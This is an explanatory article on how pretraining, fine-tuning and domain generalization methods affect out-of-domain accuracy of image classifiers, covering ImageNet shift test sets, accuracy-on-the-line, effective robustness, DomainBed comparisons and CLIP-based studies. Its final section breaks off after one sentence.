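# How pretraining and fine-tuning choices affect out-of-domain accuracy

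## What is out-of-domain accuracy, and how is it measured?

Out-of-domain (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct answers a machine-learning model gives on examples from a source absent from its task-specific training data. It is usually lower than the model's accuracy on familiar data, by anywhere from a few points to enough to make the model useless. The gap matters because people seldom use a model on exactly the kind of data it was trained on. A hospital may use a tumor detector trained on another hospital's slides, and a mapping agency may apply an old classifier to this year's satellite images.

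Some researchers have tried to close the gap with training methods designed for that purpose, an approach called domain generalization. Others have looked for better starting models and gentler ways of adapting them to a task. Since about 2020, support has grown for the claim that the starting model and its adaptation account for most of the differences in OOD accuracy, and that the special training methods account for little. Judging this claim requires careful use of terms, because the same score can look like a success or a failure depending on what it is compared with.

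### One classifier, from pretraining to a new camera

Suppose a group of ecologists wants software to identify the animal in photographs from camera traps, which are cameras left in the wild. They have labeled photographs from some of their cameras, but too few to train a large network well from scratch. They therefore start with a network that has already been through pretraining, the first and largest training stage, on broad data. A common choice of data is ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.28 million labeled training photographs in 1,000 classes.

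Such a network has a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers (its features), and a head, the final layer that turns features into a prediction. The ImageNet head is of no use here, so the ecologists attach a new one with an output for each species. They then train on their own photographs to minimize the average loss

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ its correct label, f the model and ℓ a penalty for a bad prediction. Doing this on the pooled photographs, with no special treatment of the camera each one came from, is empirical risk minimization (ERM). The name is grander than the thing: ERM is ordinary training.

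The ecologists can update all the model's weights (full fine-tuning), or freeze the backbone and train only a linear head on its features (linear probing). Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) note in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that full fine-tuning typically gives higher accuracy on familiar data.

The group first tests the model on photographs that it held back from the same cameras. This gives in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is accuracy on new examples from the source of the fine-tuning data. The group then tests the model on photographs from cameras that supplied no training images, which gives OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) used a real dataset of this kind, iWildCam, in which the cameras differ markedly in angle, lighting and background.

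The change to new cameras is a natural distribution shift, one that arises from place, time, style or collection rather than from altering the pictures. Synthetic shifts come from deliberate changes to existing images, such as added noise, simulated fog or adversarial perturbations. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

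"Out-of-domain" (OOD) is always relative to the fine-tuning data. A test on images from new cameras still counts as OOD even though the pretraining images may well have included animals photographed from the same angles. Miller and colleagues follow this convention when they study pretrained models, but acknowledge that the pretraining data make the distinction more subtle.

### Classifying with no task data at all

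The ecologists could also skip training and use a zero-shot model, which is a pretrained model applied to a task without training on that task's data. The best-known example for images is CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP models are pretrained to match images with their captions. Each has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into vectors called embeddings. Pretraining uses a contrastive loss, which adjusts both encoders so that an image and its own caption get similar embeddings and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones.

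Classification uses the same matching. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a deer" and "a photo of a fox", and the text encoder h turns each caption into an embedding. The image encoder g does the same for the photograph. The program takes the inner product of the image embedding with each caption embedding, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and predicts the class with the largest inner product.

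In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) write the same procedure as a linear head on a backbone, which shows how similar it is to the ecologists' first classifier. The class scores are f(x) = g(x)ᵀW, where the columns of W are the caption embeddings. Zero-shot CLIP computes W from the text of the captions, whereas linear probing would estimate a matrix of the same shape from labeled photographs.

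The wording of the captions affects zero-shot accuracy somewhat. Wortsman and colleagues average the embeddings of several captions per class to improve accuracy, and OpenAI writes in *CLIP*, its announcement of the model, that finding good wording can take trial and error. Zero-shot accuracy also depends on the pretraining data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits generally considered easy, OpenAI reports 88% for zero-shot CLIP and 99.75% for people. It attributes CLIP's poor result to images that pretraining had not covered.

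The terms "ID" and "OOD" also don't fit zero-shot models well, because these models have no fine-tuning set to compare a test set with. Wortsman and colleagues therefore refer instead to a reference distribution and a shifted distribution. For a fine-tuned model, reference accuracy and ID accuracy are the same.

### The test sets

Much of the evidence comes from studies that use ImageNet as the task. Researchers train or fine-tune on its 1,000 classes, measure ID accuracy on its standard test images, and measure OOD accuracy on other collections with compatible labels. Five of these collections recur across studies. The accuracies below are the ones Wortsman and colleagues list for a large zero-shot CLIP model, which scores 76.2% on ImageNet.

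| Test set | Images | Size | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, gathered by the original procedure | 10,000 images, 1,000 classes | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 30,000 images, 200 classes | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Hand-drawn sketches | 50,000 images, 1,000 classes | 60.2% |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes | 113 classes shared with ImageNet | 70.0% |
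| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an earlier network misclassified | 7,500 images, 200 classes | 77.2% |

ImageNet-R has 200 classes, and choosing among 200 is generally easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000. CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R therefore does not mean that it recognizes cartoons better than photographs. To account for the difference in class counts, Taori and colleagues compare each shifted set with the matching subset of ImageNet classes.

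Of the five test sets, ImageNet-V2 looks the most like the original. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the construction of the ImageNet test set as closely as they could, using the original labeling instructions and photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points, far more than the sampling error of about one point either way for 10,000 images. The newest models lost slightly less than the old ones, whereas they should have lost the most if a decade of tuning had fitted models to the particular images of the old test set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. Taori and colleagues report that people do about equally well on both sets, so the loss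 is a shortcoming of the models.

The other four sets differ from ImageNet more obviously. ImageNet's annotators were told to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", according to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), and ImageNet-R consists of the kinds of images they were told to exclude. Its makers searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon" and paid workers to pick the images that matched. They used only 200 classes, partly because people can't reliably tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier, according to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, according to *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025). ObjectNet's labels have been criticized, but Taori and colleagues cite a re-examination that still found a substantial drop in accuracy after accounting for the label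 problems. ImageNet-A's makers downloaded a large number of labeled images and kept the ones that a ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, got wrong, so a ResNet-50 scores low on ImageNet-A by construction.

WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. It includes iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17. FMoW consists of satellite images, with training data from 2002 to 2013 and test data from 2016 to 2018, and the score is accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. In Camelyon17, the model must decide whether a patch of tissue contains tumor. The test patches come from a hospital that contributed no training data, and hospitals differ in how they stain and scan their slides.

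*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) standardized the protocol for domain generalization research in a software testbed, DomainBed. Researchers train a model on all but one of a dataset's domains and test it on the one held out. They repeat this for each domain and average the scores. PACS, one of DomainBed's seven datasets, has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. With ordinary training, accuracy was 97.8% on held-out photographs and 78.0% on held-out cartoons. The backbone was a pretrained ResNet-50, and such networks are pretrained mostly on photographs, so the model had already trained on photographs even when they were the held-out domain.

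DomainBed also required researchers to state how they choose a model's settings without using the test domain, which earlier papers had often left vague. They can choose by accuracy on held-back images from the training domains, or hide each training domain in turn and choose by accuracy on the hidden domains. Choosing by accuracy on the test domain itself uses data that should be off limits, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow it only when it is openly labeled an "oracle". Choosing this way raised average scores by about two points, more than any specialized method's advantage over ERM under any of the three rules.

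### Accuracy on the line

When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 against its accuracy on the original test set, the points fell close to the line new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points. The models' ranking hardly changed. Taori and colleagues extended the plot to other natural shifts, fitting the line to 78 standard models trained only on ImageNet, without any technique to improve robustness. The fit was nearly perfect for ImageNet-V2 and almost as good for ObjectNet (r² of 0.95, where 1 means that ID accuracy predicts shifted accuracy exactly).

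They fitted the line after rescaling both axes, because a straight line can extend beyond the 0 to 100% range of possible accuracies. The logit scale replaces an accuracy p with ln(p/(1−p)), which ranges from minus infinity to plus infinity. The probit scale, which Miller and colleagues used, maps accuracy to the same range using the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function.

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and found the pattern beyond ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark, R² was 0.997 across 1,060 models for one reproduced test set, and on FMoW it was 0.984. Nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests fell on the same line as deep networks. Longer training, different settings or more data from the same source moved a model up the line but rarely off it. Older theory gave no reason to expect this, because it bounds the difference between the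 two accuracies by a distance between the two distributions, which allows almost any arrangement of points inside a wide band.

A toy model in the same paper shows one way such a line could arise. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds centered at +μ and −μ with spread σ, and a linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The distribution shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and moves the centers along a random direction Δ. The quantity inside Φ then becomes α/γ times its original value, plus a term proportional to θ·Δ. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ fixed beforehand, so the last term nearly vanishes and all the classifiers lie near one line of slope α/γ on the probit scale.

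The argument holds only if θ is independent of Δ, as it is when a model has learned only from the source data. Pretraining on other data can break this independence, because those data may contain information about the shift. The model can then lie above the line.

Models trained from scratch tend to fall on a line when out-of-domain accuracy is plotted against in-domain accuracy, and some pretrained models depart from it. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining followed by fine-tuning raised both accuracies on CIFAR-10 and FMoW but kept the models on the same line as those trained from scratch. On iWildCam, the pretrained models followed a different line. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later compared 55 pretrained models, fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 trained on ImageNet from scratch. Several pretrained models rose well above the line on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, none exceeded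 it by more than 1.80 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs.

Some shifts have no single line against which to measure a model's OOD accuracy. On Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the scatter. For Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that it varied along the same directions, R² rose to 0.93, which fits the toy model. On ImageNet-A the line has a bend. Networks less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to filter the images score near chance, while above that level each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The linear relationship is common enough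 to base a measure on, but researchers have to check for it on each new shift.

### Effective robustness

The measure is effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues proposed: accuracy under shift beyond what ID accuracy predicts. In the notation of Wortsman and colleagues,

ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f)),

where Acc_shift(f) is the accuracy of model f on the shifted test, Acc_ref(f) its accuracy on the reference test, and β the curve fitted to the baseline models. A model on the curve has ρ = 0.

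In a hypothetical example, the fitted line has slope 1 and intercept −1 on the logit scale. A model with 80% ID accuracy has a logit of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Subtracting 1 gives 0.386, which converts back to a predicted accuracy under shift of 1/(1 + e^(−0.386)), or about 59.5%. If the model actually scores 70% under shift, its effective robustness is about 10.5 points.

Suppose a second model has 90% ID accuracy and scores exactly the 76.8% OOD accuracy that the line predicts. Its OOD accuracy is almost seven points higher than the first model's, but its effective robustness is zero. It is a better classifier in general, as a larger network or more photographs from the same cameras might make it. An ecologist who wants correct labels from a new camera should still pick the second model. Researchers use effective robustness to determine whether an intervention improved OOD accuracy by more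 than the gain in ID accuracy would predict.

An intervention can also raise effective robustness while lowering shifted accuracy, which is why Taori and colleagues pair the measure with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the intervention causes. On a test that takes the worst prediction among neighboring video frames, networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. For the ResNet-50 networks among them, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points. These ResNet-50 networks were above the line mainly because their ID accuracy had dropped, and a user would have been better off with a network that had not had this training.

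Effective robustness also depends on which models were used to fit β, so figures from papers with different baselines are not strictly comparable. On a shift like Camelyon17, where models with equal ID accuracy can have OOD accuracies spread over 45 points, β predicts almost none of the variation and subtracting it has little meaning. In that case only OOD accuracy itself is worth comparing, preferably over several training runs.

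## Do domain generalization methods add accuracy once the starting model is strong?

Domain generalization methods exploit a fact that ERM ignores, namely that the training data come from several known domains. Most of the older methods push a network to treat these domains alike, in the hope that it will then treat a new domain the same way. CORAL is a good example because it is simple and has done about as well as any of them. It computes the mean μᵢ and the covariance matrix Cᵢ of the backbone's features on each training domain i, and minimizes

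average loss + λ Σ (‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖²),

where the sum runs over pairs of training domains and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If training succeeds, the features of photographs and the features of sketches end up with similar averages and similar correlations. Nothing guarantees that the features of cartoons will follow suit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that every method of this kind assumes that something stays constant across domains, and that nobody can test the assumption in advance.

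### Small margins over ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight specialized methods on DomainBed's seven datasets. These are PACS, two sets of handwritten digits (one rotated, one colored) and four other image collections. VLCS combines photographs from four older datasets. Office-Home shows 65 kinds of everyday object as art, clipart, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Terra Incognita contains camera-trap images from four locations, and DomainNet has 586,575 images of 345 classes in six styles.

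For every method and every held-out domain, they drew 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best one under each selection rule. They ran the entire study three times with new random choices, so that a method could not win through one lucky search. This meant training 45,900 networks, all of which started from a pretrained ResNet-50 except the digit classifiers. The table gives the averages over the seven datasets when the settings are chosen by accuracy on held-back images from the training domains.

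| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Matches the mean and covariance of features across domains | 67.2% |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of images from different domains | 67.1% |
| ERM | Nothing | 67.0% |
| MLDG | Uses meta-learning to practice generalizing across domains | 66.8% |
| MMD | Matches feature distributions with a different distance | 66.8% |
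| DANN | Seeks features that a second network cannot trace to a domain | 66.4% |
| C-DANN | Does the same as DANN within each class | 66.1% |
| IRM | Seeks features for which one linear classifier is best in every domain | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to domains with larger errors | 65.5% |

Only two methods beat ERM, by 0.1 and 0.2 points. Group DRO and IRM came last, mainly because they scored 33.7% and 35.7% on DomainNet, compared with ERM's 41.2%. When settings were chosen using held-out training domains, MMD did best, beating ERM by 0.9 points. But that lead came entirely from the colored digits, where MMD's score had a standard error of three points.

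ERM did well partly because this version was stronger than those in earlier papers. It reached 85.7% on PACS, where the best published result for any method was 84.5%, and 67.5% on Office-Home, where the best was 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the gains came from a larger network (most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used a ResNet-18), stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. They add that rival methods might also improve with the same changes, so their result does not refute the earlier papers.

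Margins this small are hard to tell apart from differences between laboratories. On Terra Incognita, ERM with a ResNet-50 scored 47.2% in the original DomainBed paper, 46.1% in later results from DomainBed's repository, as listed in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), and 49.0% in a rerun for *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026). A much larger margin also shrank in that rerun. IB-ERM, a 2021 method, had a published accuracy of 56.4% on Terra Incognita, ten points above the repository's figure for ERM. In the rerun it scored 50.3%, which is 1.3 points above ERM, and on Office-Home it scored 1.5 points below ERM. The researchers who did the rerun were promoting their own method and may not have tuned IB-ERM as carefully as its inventors did.

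Recent papers still claim larger gains. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports that a contrastive method, which strengthens the connections between images of the same class, raised accuracy from 67.6% under ERM to 73.5%. With fewer labels, it reports gains of 14.6 and 16.3 points. These figures come from the method's developers, just as IB-ERM's 56.4% came from its own developers.

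### The comparison repeated in 2026

Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran 410,400 training runs on networks that recognize activities such as walking or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. The held-out domain was either another dataset or another position of the phone on the body. None of 12 alternative training objectives was significantly better than ERM overall. ERM++ came closest on new datasets, 0.8 points ahead of ERM. It is essentially a more careful way to fine-tune that warms up the classifier first and averages the weights during training.

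Self-supervised pretraining added little here too, with a best average gain of 1.9 points, for new phone positions. Combinations of objective, pretraining and architecture gained more, up to 2.9 points on new datasets and 4.9 on new positions. But Napoli and Borin ranked 260 such combinations by accuracy on the held-out domains, so the largest gains are probably partly due to luck. The study also has limited bearing on strong starting models, because its networks were small and none had web-scale pretraining.

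In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine several kinds of input, such as video with sound. They call the gains over ERM "marginal", but the gains varied by task. The best method in each case beat ERM by 1.0 point at judging sentiment, by four to six points at recognizing kitchen activities, and by 8.3 points at diagnosing motor faults. No method was best throughout. MBCD led on kitchen activities with two of the four combinations of inputs, but came last on motor faults, below ERM. Picking the best method after seeing the target results overstates its gain, and each figure is an average of only three runs. Dong and colleagues used a small four-layer network for motor faults, and networks pretrained on large video and sound collections for kitchen activities. The larger gain on motor faults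 fits the idea that methods matter more when the starting model is weak, though one dataset can't establish it.

The statistical limits are clearest in Gupta and Sethi (2026), *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*. In 384 runs with a ResNet-50, they tested a method that rescales the features of each training domain by a learned number. It scored below ERM on all four datasets, by 1.61 points on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their main test treats each dataset as one observation and calculates how often randomly assigned plus and minus signs would give a result at least as extreme. Four signs have 2⁴ = 16 arrangements, and only all plus or all minus would be as extreme as the observed result, so the p-value is 2/16 = 0.125. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with four datasets. With five,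 the minimum is 2/32 = 0.0625, which is still above the usual threshold of 0.05. A programming defect also left one term of the method's loss at zero throughout, so the runs did not test the full method.

### Changing the backbone instead

In *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022) used simple training to fine-tune different pretrained networks on ordinary photographs alone, then tested them on the other styles. Average accuracy on Office-Home rose from 64.1% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on standard ImageNet to 83.5% with ConvNeXt-XL, a much larger network pretrained on 14.1 million images in 22,000 classes. On DomainNet, the same change raised accuracy from 30.2% to 45.3%. The 19.4-point gain on Office-Home compares with a 1.1-point lead for CORAL over ERM on the same dataset in DomainBed.

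That comparison favors changing the backbone, since ConvNeXt-XL differs from the ResNet-50 in architecture, size and pretraining data. A fairer comparison is with Swin-T, a transformer of similar size (27 million weights against the ResNet-50's 23 million) pretrained on the same images. Swin-T beat the ResNet-50 by 3.7 points on average, still more than any method's average gain in DomainBed. The benefit of using a transformer depended heavily on the test. DeiT-S, another small transformer, beat the ResNet-50 by 15.7 points on paintings of birds but by only 2.0 on DomainNet.

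Kim and colleagues also looked at domain adaptation methods, which train on unlabeled images from the target domain. Without any such images, ConvNeXt-XL beat the best ResNet-50 with adaptation by 10.7 points on Office-Home. Adding CDAN, an adaptation method from 2018, still raised ConvNeXt-XL's accuracy from 83.5% to 89.5% on Office-Home and from 45.3% to 51.2% on DomainNet.

The ranking of the methods changed with the backbone. MDD, published a year after CDAN, was two points ahead of it on Office-Home with a ResNet-50 but three points behind with ConvNeXt-XL. DANN, in its adaptation form, lowered ConvNeXt-XL's accuracy on camera-trap photographs from 81.5% to 66.2%. A method's results on an old backbone are therefore a poor guide to its results on a new one.

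The evidence is mixed on whether the advantage of domain generalization methods shrinks as backbones improve. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tested a method that gives the classifier information about the domain, for example through the phrase "a pencil sketch". Its gain over ERM on PACS tended to diminish with larger models, perhaps partly because the method's scores, which reached 98.59%, left little room for improvement. *Adaptive Methods for Aggregated Domain Generalization* (2021) found the opposite trend when it compared three sources of pretraining for the same ResNet-50 architecture. The version pretrained on over a billion images was the most accurate, and the method's relative gain over ERM rose with the scale of pretraining. This method relies on the pretrained features to separate the domains, so it stands to benefit from better features.

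More pretraining data does not always help, either. *When Domain Generalization meets Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) tested one method with five starting models on PACS, for a related task in which some classes are new. Accuracy was 54.98% with an ImageNet ResNet-50 but only 25.39% with a CLIP ResNet-50, although CLIP was pretrained on more data. With a CLIP ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, it was 90.07%.

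### Many methods on one CLIP backbone

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) compared methods starting from the same strong backbone, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. This is an open counterpart of CLIP, pretrained on the roughly 400 million captioned images of LAION-400M. They used DomainBed's usual test on its five non-digit datasets.

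Several of the tested methods belong to a newer family that tries to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. MIRO penalizes a network when its intermediate features drift from those of the pretrained network. CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones, and its loss uses the pretrained text encoder, which ties the model's outputs to CLIP's original ones.

The zero-shot model averaged 71.5% and ERM, which is ordinary fine-tuning on labeled images, averaged 65.5%, so fine-tuning made the model six points worse at the task. CORAL, which matches features across domains, averaged 65.0% and so gained nothing over ERM on this backbone. LP-FT, which trains the head before the rest of the network, reached 66.3%. MIRO reached 75.0% and CLIPood 78.1%, which is 12.6 points above ERM.

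DomainBed's original results gave no reason to expect a change of method to add as much as CLIPood's 12.6 points. Nearly half of that gain (6.0 points) only restores the accuracy the model had before fine-tuning. The other 6.6 points are an improvement over the zero-shot model, and about three quarters of that comes from Terra Incognita, where accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.5%. On the other four datasets, the change from the zero-shot model ranged from −0.2 to 4.1 points.

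MIRO and CLIPood were introduced as domain generalization methods, and if they count as such, the claim that these methods add little is wrong by a wide margin. But both are ways to fine-tune gently, and neither works by comparing the training domains with one another, as CORAL does. The results support the narrower claim that protecting the pretrained model has improved accuracy, while the older idea of making domains look alike has not.

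Differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. Teterwak and colleagues used default settings for ERM, including a single learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but ran CLIPood with its original code and settings. DomainBed had already shown that careful tuning can substantially improve ERM, and a lower learning rate might have reduced the damage from fine-tuning. Still, CLIPood beat ERM on all five datasets, by 5.5 to 19.5 points, so tuning would have to improve ERM a great deal to close the gap.

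### Well-aligned and poorly aligned images

Teterwak and colleagues suspected that the successful methods were living off what the backbone already knew. To check, they gave every test image an alignment score, computed before any fine-tuning:

s(x, y) = g(x)·h(t) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖h(t)‖).

Here g and h are CLIP's image and text encoders, and t is a caption for the image's correct label y. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image and caption embeddings. A high score means pretraining had already brought the image and its label close together.

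They then removed images from both ends of the scale. They found that many images with very low scores had wrong labels. Among images scoring between 0.05 and 0.10, for example, the share of wrong labels ranged from 14% in VLCS to 55% in Terra Incognita. They discarded everything below 0.15, which removed 12.41% of the images in VLCS, 7.64% in DomainNet, and about 3% or less in each of the other datasets. Images scoring above 0.4 often contained the label as written text, which CLIP can read, so they discarded the few images in that range too. They split the remainder at 0.21. All training still used the full datasets.

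The table gives average accuracies over the five datasets. The column for all images includes those that the filtering removed.

| Method | How it works | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Matches features across domains | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| ERM | Ordinary full fine-tuning | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| LP-FT | Trains the head first | 66.3% | 72.0% | 47.7% |
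| SAGM | Looks for solutions where small weight changes matter little | 67.3% | 73.2% | 46.9% |
| Zero-shot | No fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| SWAD | Averages weights over an interval chosen on source data | 72.2% | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| Attention tuning | Updates only the attention layers | 72.7% | 78.4% | 51.8% |
| MPA | Averages weights after an initial period | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| VL2V-SD | Trains the model toward CLIP's own image and text outputs | 74.9% | 81.6% | 53.7% |
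| MIRO | Keeps features near the pretrained ones | 75.0% | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| MIRO + SWAD | Combines the two | 77.0% | 83.6% | 55.3% |
| MIRO + MPA | Combines the two | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | Keeps weights and outputs near the pretrained ones | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on the target | Uses labeled images from every domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Every method did far worse on the poorly aligned images. CLIPood's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 57.1%, and ERM's from 71.1% to 47.0%. CLIPood trailed a model trained on the target domain by 6.3 points when alignment was good and by 18.7 points when it was poor. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and learn few new features that generalize.

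Some of this contrast comes from how they chose the threshold between the groups. They set it at 0.21, where accuracy began to climb in a plot of accuracy against alignment for VL2V-SD, one of the methods under test. They call the choice somewhat subjective and released the scores so that others can try different thresholds. Wrong labels are also common just above the lower cutoff. Between 0.15 and 0.20, 11% of the inspected samples for DomainNet, 12% for Office-Home and 23% for Terra Incognita had wrong labels, which lower a good model's score. The model trained on the target fell by 15.2 points from one group to the other, more than half of CLIPood's fall of 27.6, so much of the drop must come from images that are mislabeled or hard for any model.

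Terra Incognita again strongly affects the averages. On its poorly aligned images, CLIPood scored 19.9%, against 83.2% for the model trained on the target. Excluding this dataset reduces CLIPood's average shortfall from 18.7 points to 7.6 on poorly aligned images, and nearly to zero on well-aligned ones. On the poorly aligned images of Office-Home, CLIPood scored two points higher than the model trained on the target.

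Preserving what the model learned in pretraining also helped on images that the pretrained model handled badly. CLIPood beat ERM by 13.6 points on well-aligned images and by 10.1 points on poorly aligned ones. It also gained more over the zero-shot model on poorly aligned images (9.0 points) than on well-aligned ones (5.7 points), which is hard to reconcile with the view that it learned almost nothing new. However, the poorly aligned images were selected because the zero-shot model was weak on them, so almost any other model would look better by comparison.

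On PACS, fine-tuning with CLIPood corrected 70 of the zero-shot model's mistakes on well-aligned images but introduced 179 new ones. On poorly aligned images, it corrected 62 mistakes, left 98 uncorrected and introduced 15 new ones.

In the poorly aligned images, the labeled object is often small or shares the picture with something more prominent, as when a photograph labeled "car" mostly shows historic buildings. The alignment score also separates easy from hard images better than similarity to the pretraining data does. When Teterwak and colleagues divided the images by their similarity to the nearest picture in LAION-400M, accuracy on PACS was 97.2% for the more similar images and 95.6% for the less similar ones. On VLCS, the less similar images had the higher accuracy.

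The gap between well-aligned and poorly aligned images also appeared with other backbones. On the Office-Home images that OpenCLIP aligned poorly, MIRO with MPA scored 60.0% with OpenCLIP, 57.0% with OpenAI's CLIP and 58.9% with DINOv2, a model pretrained on images without captions. On the well-aligned images, all three scored at least 87.4%. Teterwak and colleagues attribute the similar results across backbones to similar pretraining data from the web, but they would also arise if the poorly aligned images were hard for every model.

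The final experiment replaced the strong starting model, CLIP, with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. With MPA used for both, average accuracy on the five datasets fell from 73.6% to 28.0%. The two networks also differ in architecture, but the 45.6-point gap is more than three times the gap between CLIPood and ERM.

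## Does a larger model alone generalize better?

A larger model has more weights. ConvNeXt-XL beat a ResNet-50 by 19.4 points on Office-Home, but it also had more pretraining data and a newer design. Measuring the effect of size alone requires comparing models that differ only in size.

The answer also depends on what "generalize better" means. A larger model might have higher OOD accuracy, a smaller gap between ID and OOD accuracy, or higher effective robustness, which is OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts. The hypothetical networks below show how these measures can rank the same networks differently. Their predicted OOD accuracies use the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNet-V2.

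| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Gap | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70.0% | 57.5% | 12.5 | 57.5% | 0 |
| Large, same training data | 80.0% | 68.6% | 11.4 | 68.6% | 0 |
| Small, other training data | 70.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 57.5% | 2.5 |

The large network is 11.1 points more accurate on the new photographs than the first small network, and its gap is 1.1 points narrower. Its effective robustness is still zero, and the gap narrows only because the line's slope is slightly greater than 1. The network in the last row has the highest effective robustness of the three, although the large network is more accurate on the new photographs.

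The gap can also widen while OOD accuracy rises. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model scores 80% on familiar data and 75% under shift, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate under shift, but its gap is 14 points rather than five.

### Image classifiers trained on the same photographs

The 78 ImageNet classifiers that Taori and colleagues used to fit their lines range from AlexNet, from 2012, to the much newer EfficientNet. The line for ImageNet-V2 fit almost perfectly, which left almost no variation for model size to explain. The fit was looser on YTBB-Robust, a set of video frames (r² of 0.83). Taori and colleagues attributed this to categories that match ImageNet's poorly, and perhaps to the small number of test images.

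This is good evidence against the third claim, although it was not a controlled test of size. Newer networks also differ from older ones in their layers and training settings, so we can't tell how much of the gain in ID accuracy came from extra weights. But the combined changes in size and design did not give the networks extra accuracy under shift. If size did have a hidden benefit, the other changes would have had to cancel it almost exactly across dozens of networks.

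The steep gains on ImageNet-A are also weak evidence that a larger model alone generalizes better. Those images were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and a better network makes different mistakes, so its accuracy on them rises quickly.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* found that larger models can improve robustness to real-world shifts, contrary to claims in earlier work. This is compatible with the finding above if larger models make fewer mistakes on both shifted and ordinary images. On that paper's ImageNet-R dataset, Taori and colleagues found broadly the same pattern as on their other shifts. The models that stood out had mostly trained on more data, with effective robustness of up to 29.1 points. DeepAugment, a way of altering training images that *The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced, reached 11.2 points when combined with a second augmentation method.

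*The Many Faces of Robustness* also found that some methods consistently helped with changes in texture and local image statistics but not with changes in geography. So if a larger model were more accurate on cartoons, that would be weak evidence that it would also be more accurate on photographs from another country.

OpenAI's CLIP models allow a similar comparison with far more data. They come in several sizes, all pretrained on the same 400 million captioned images, and the larger ones are generally more accurate zero-shot, which supports the first claim. But even the small CLIP models lie well above the line for ImageNet classifiers, so size cannot be the main reason CLIP models lie above it.

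### Why released models are hard to compare

When developers enlarge a model, they usually also give it more data, more compute and a newer training recipe, and then publish the combination under one name.

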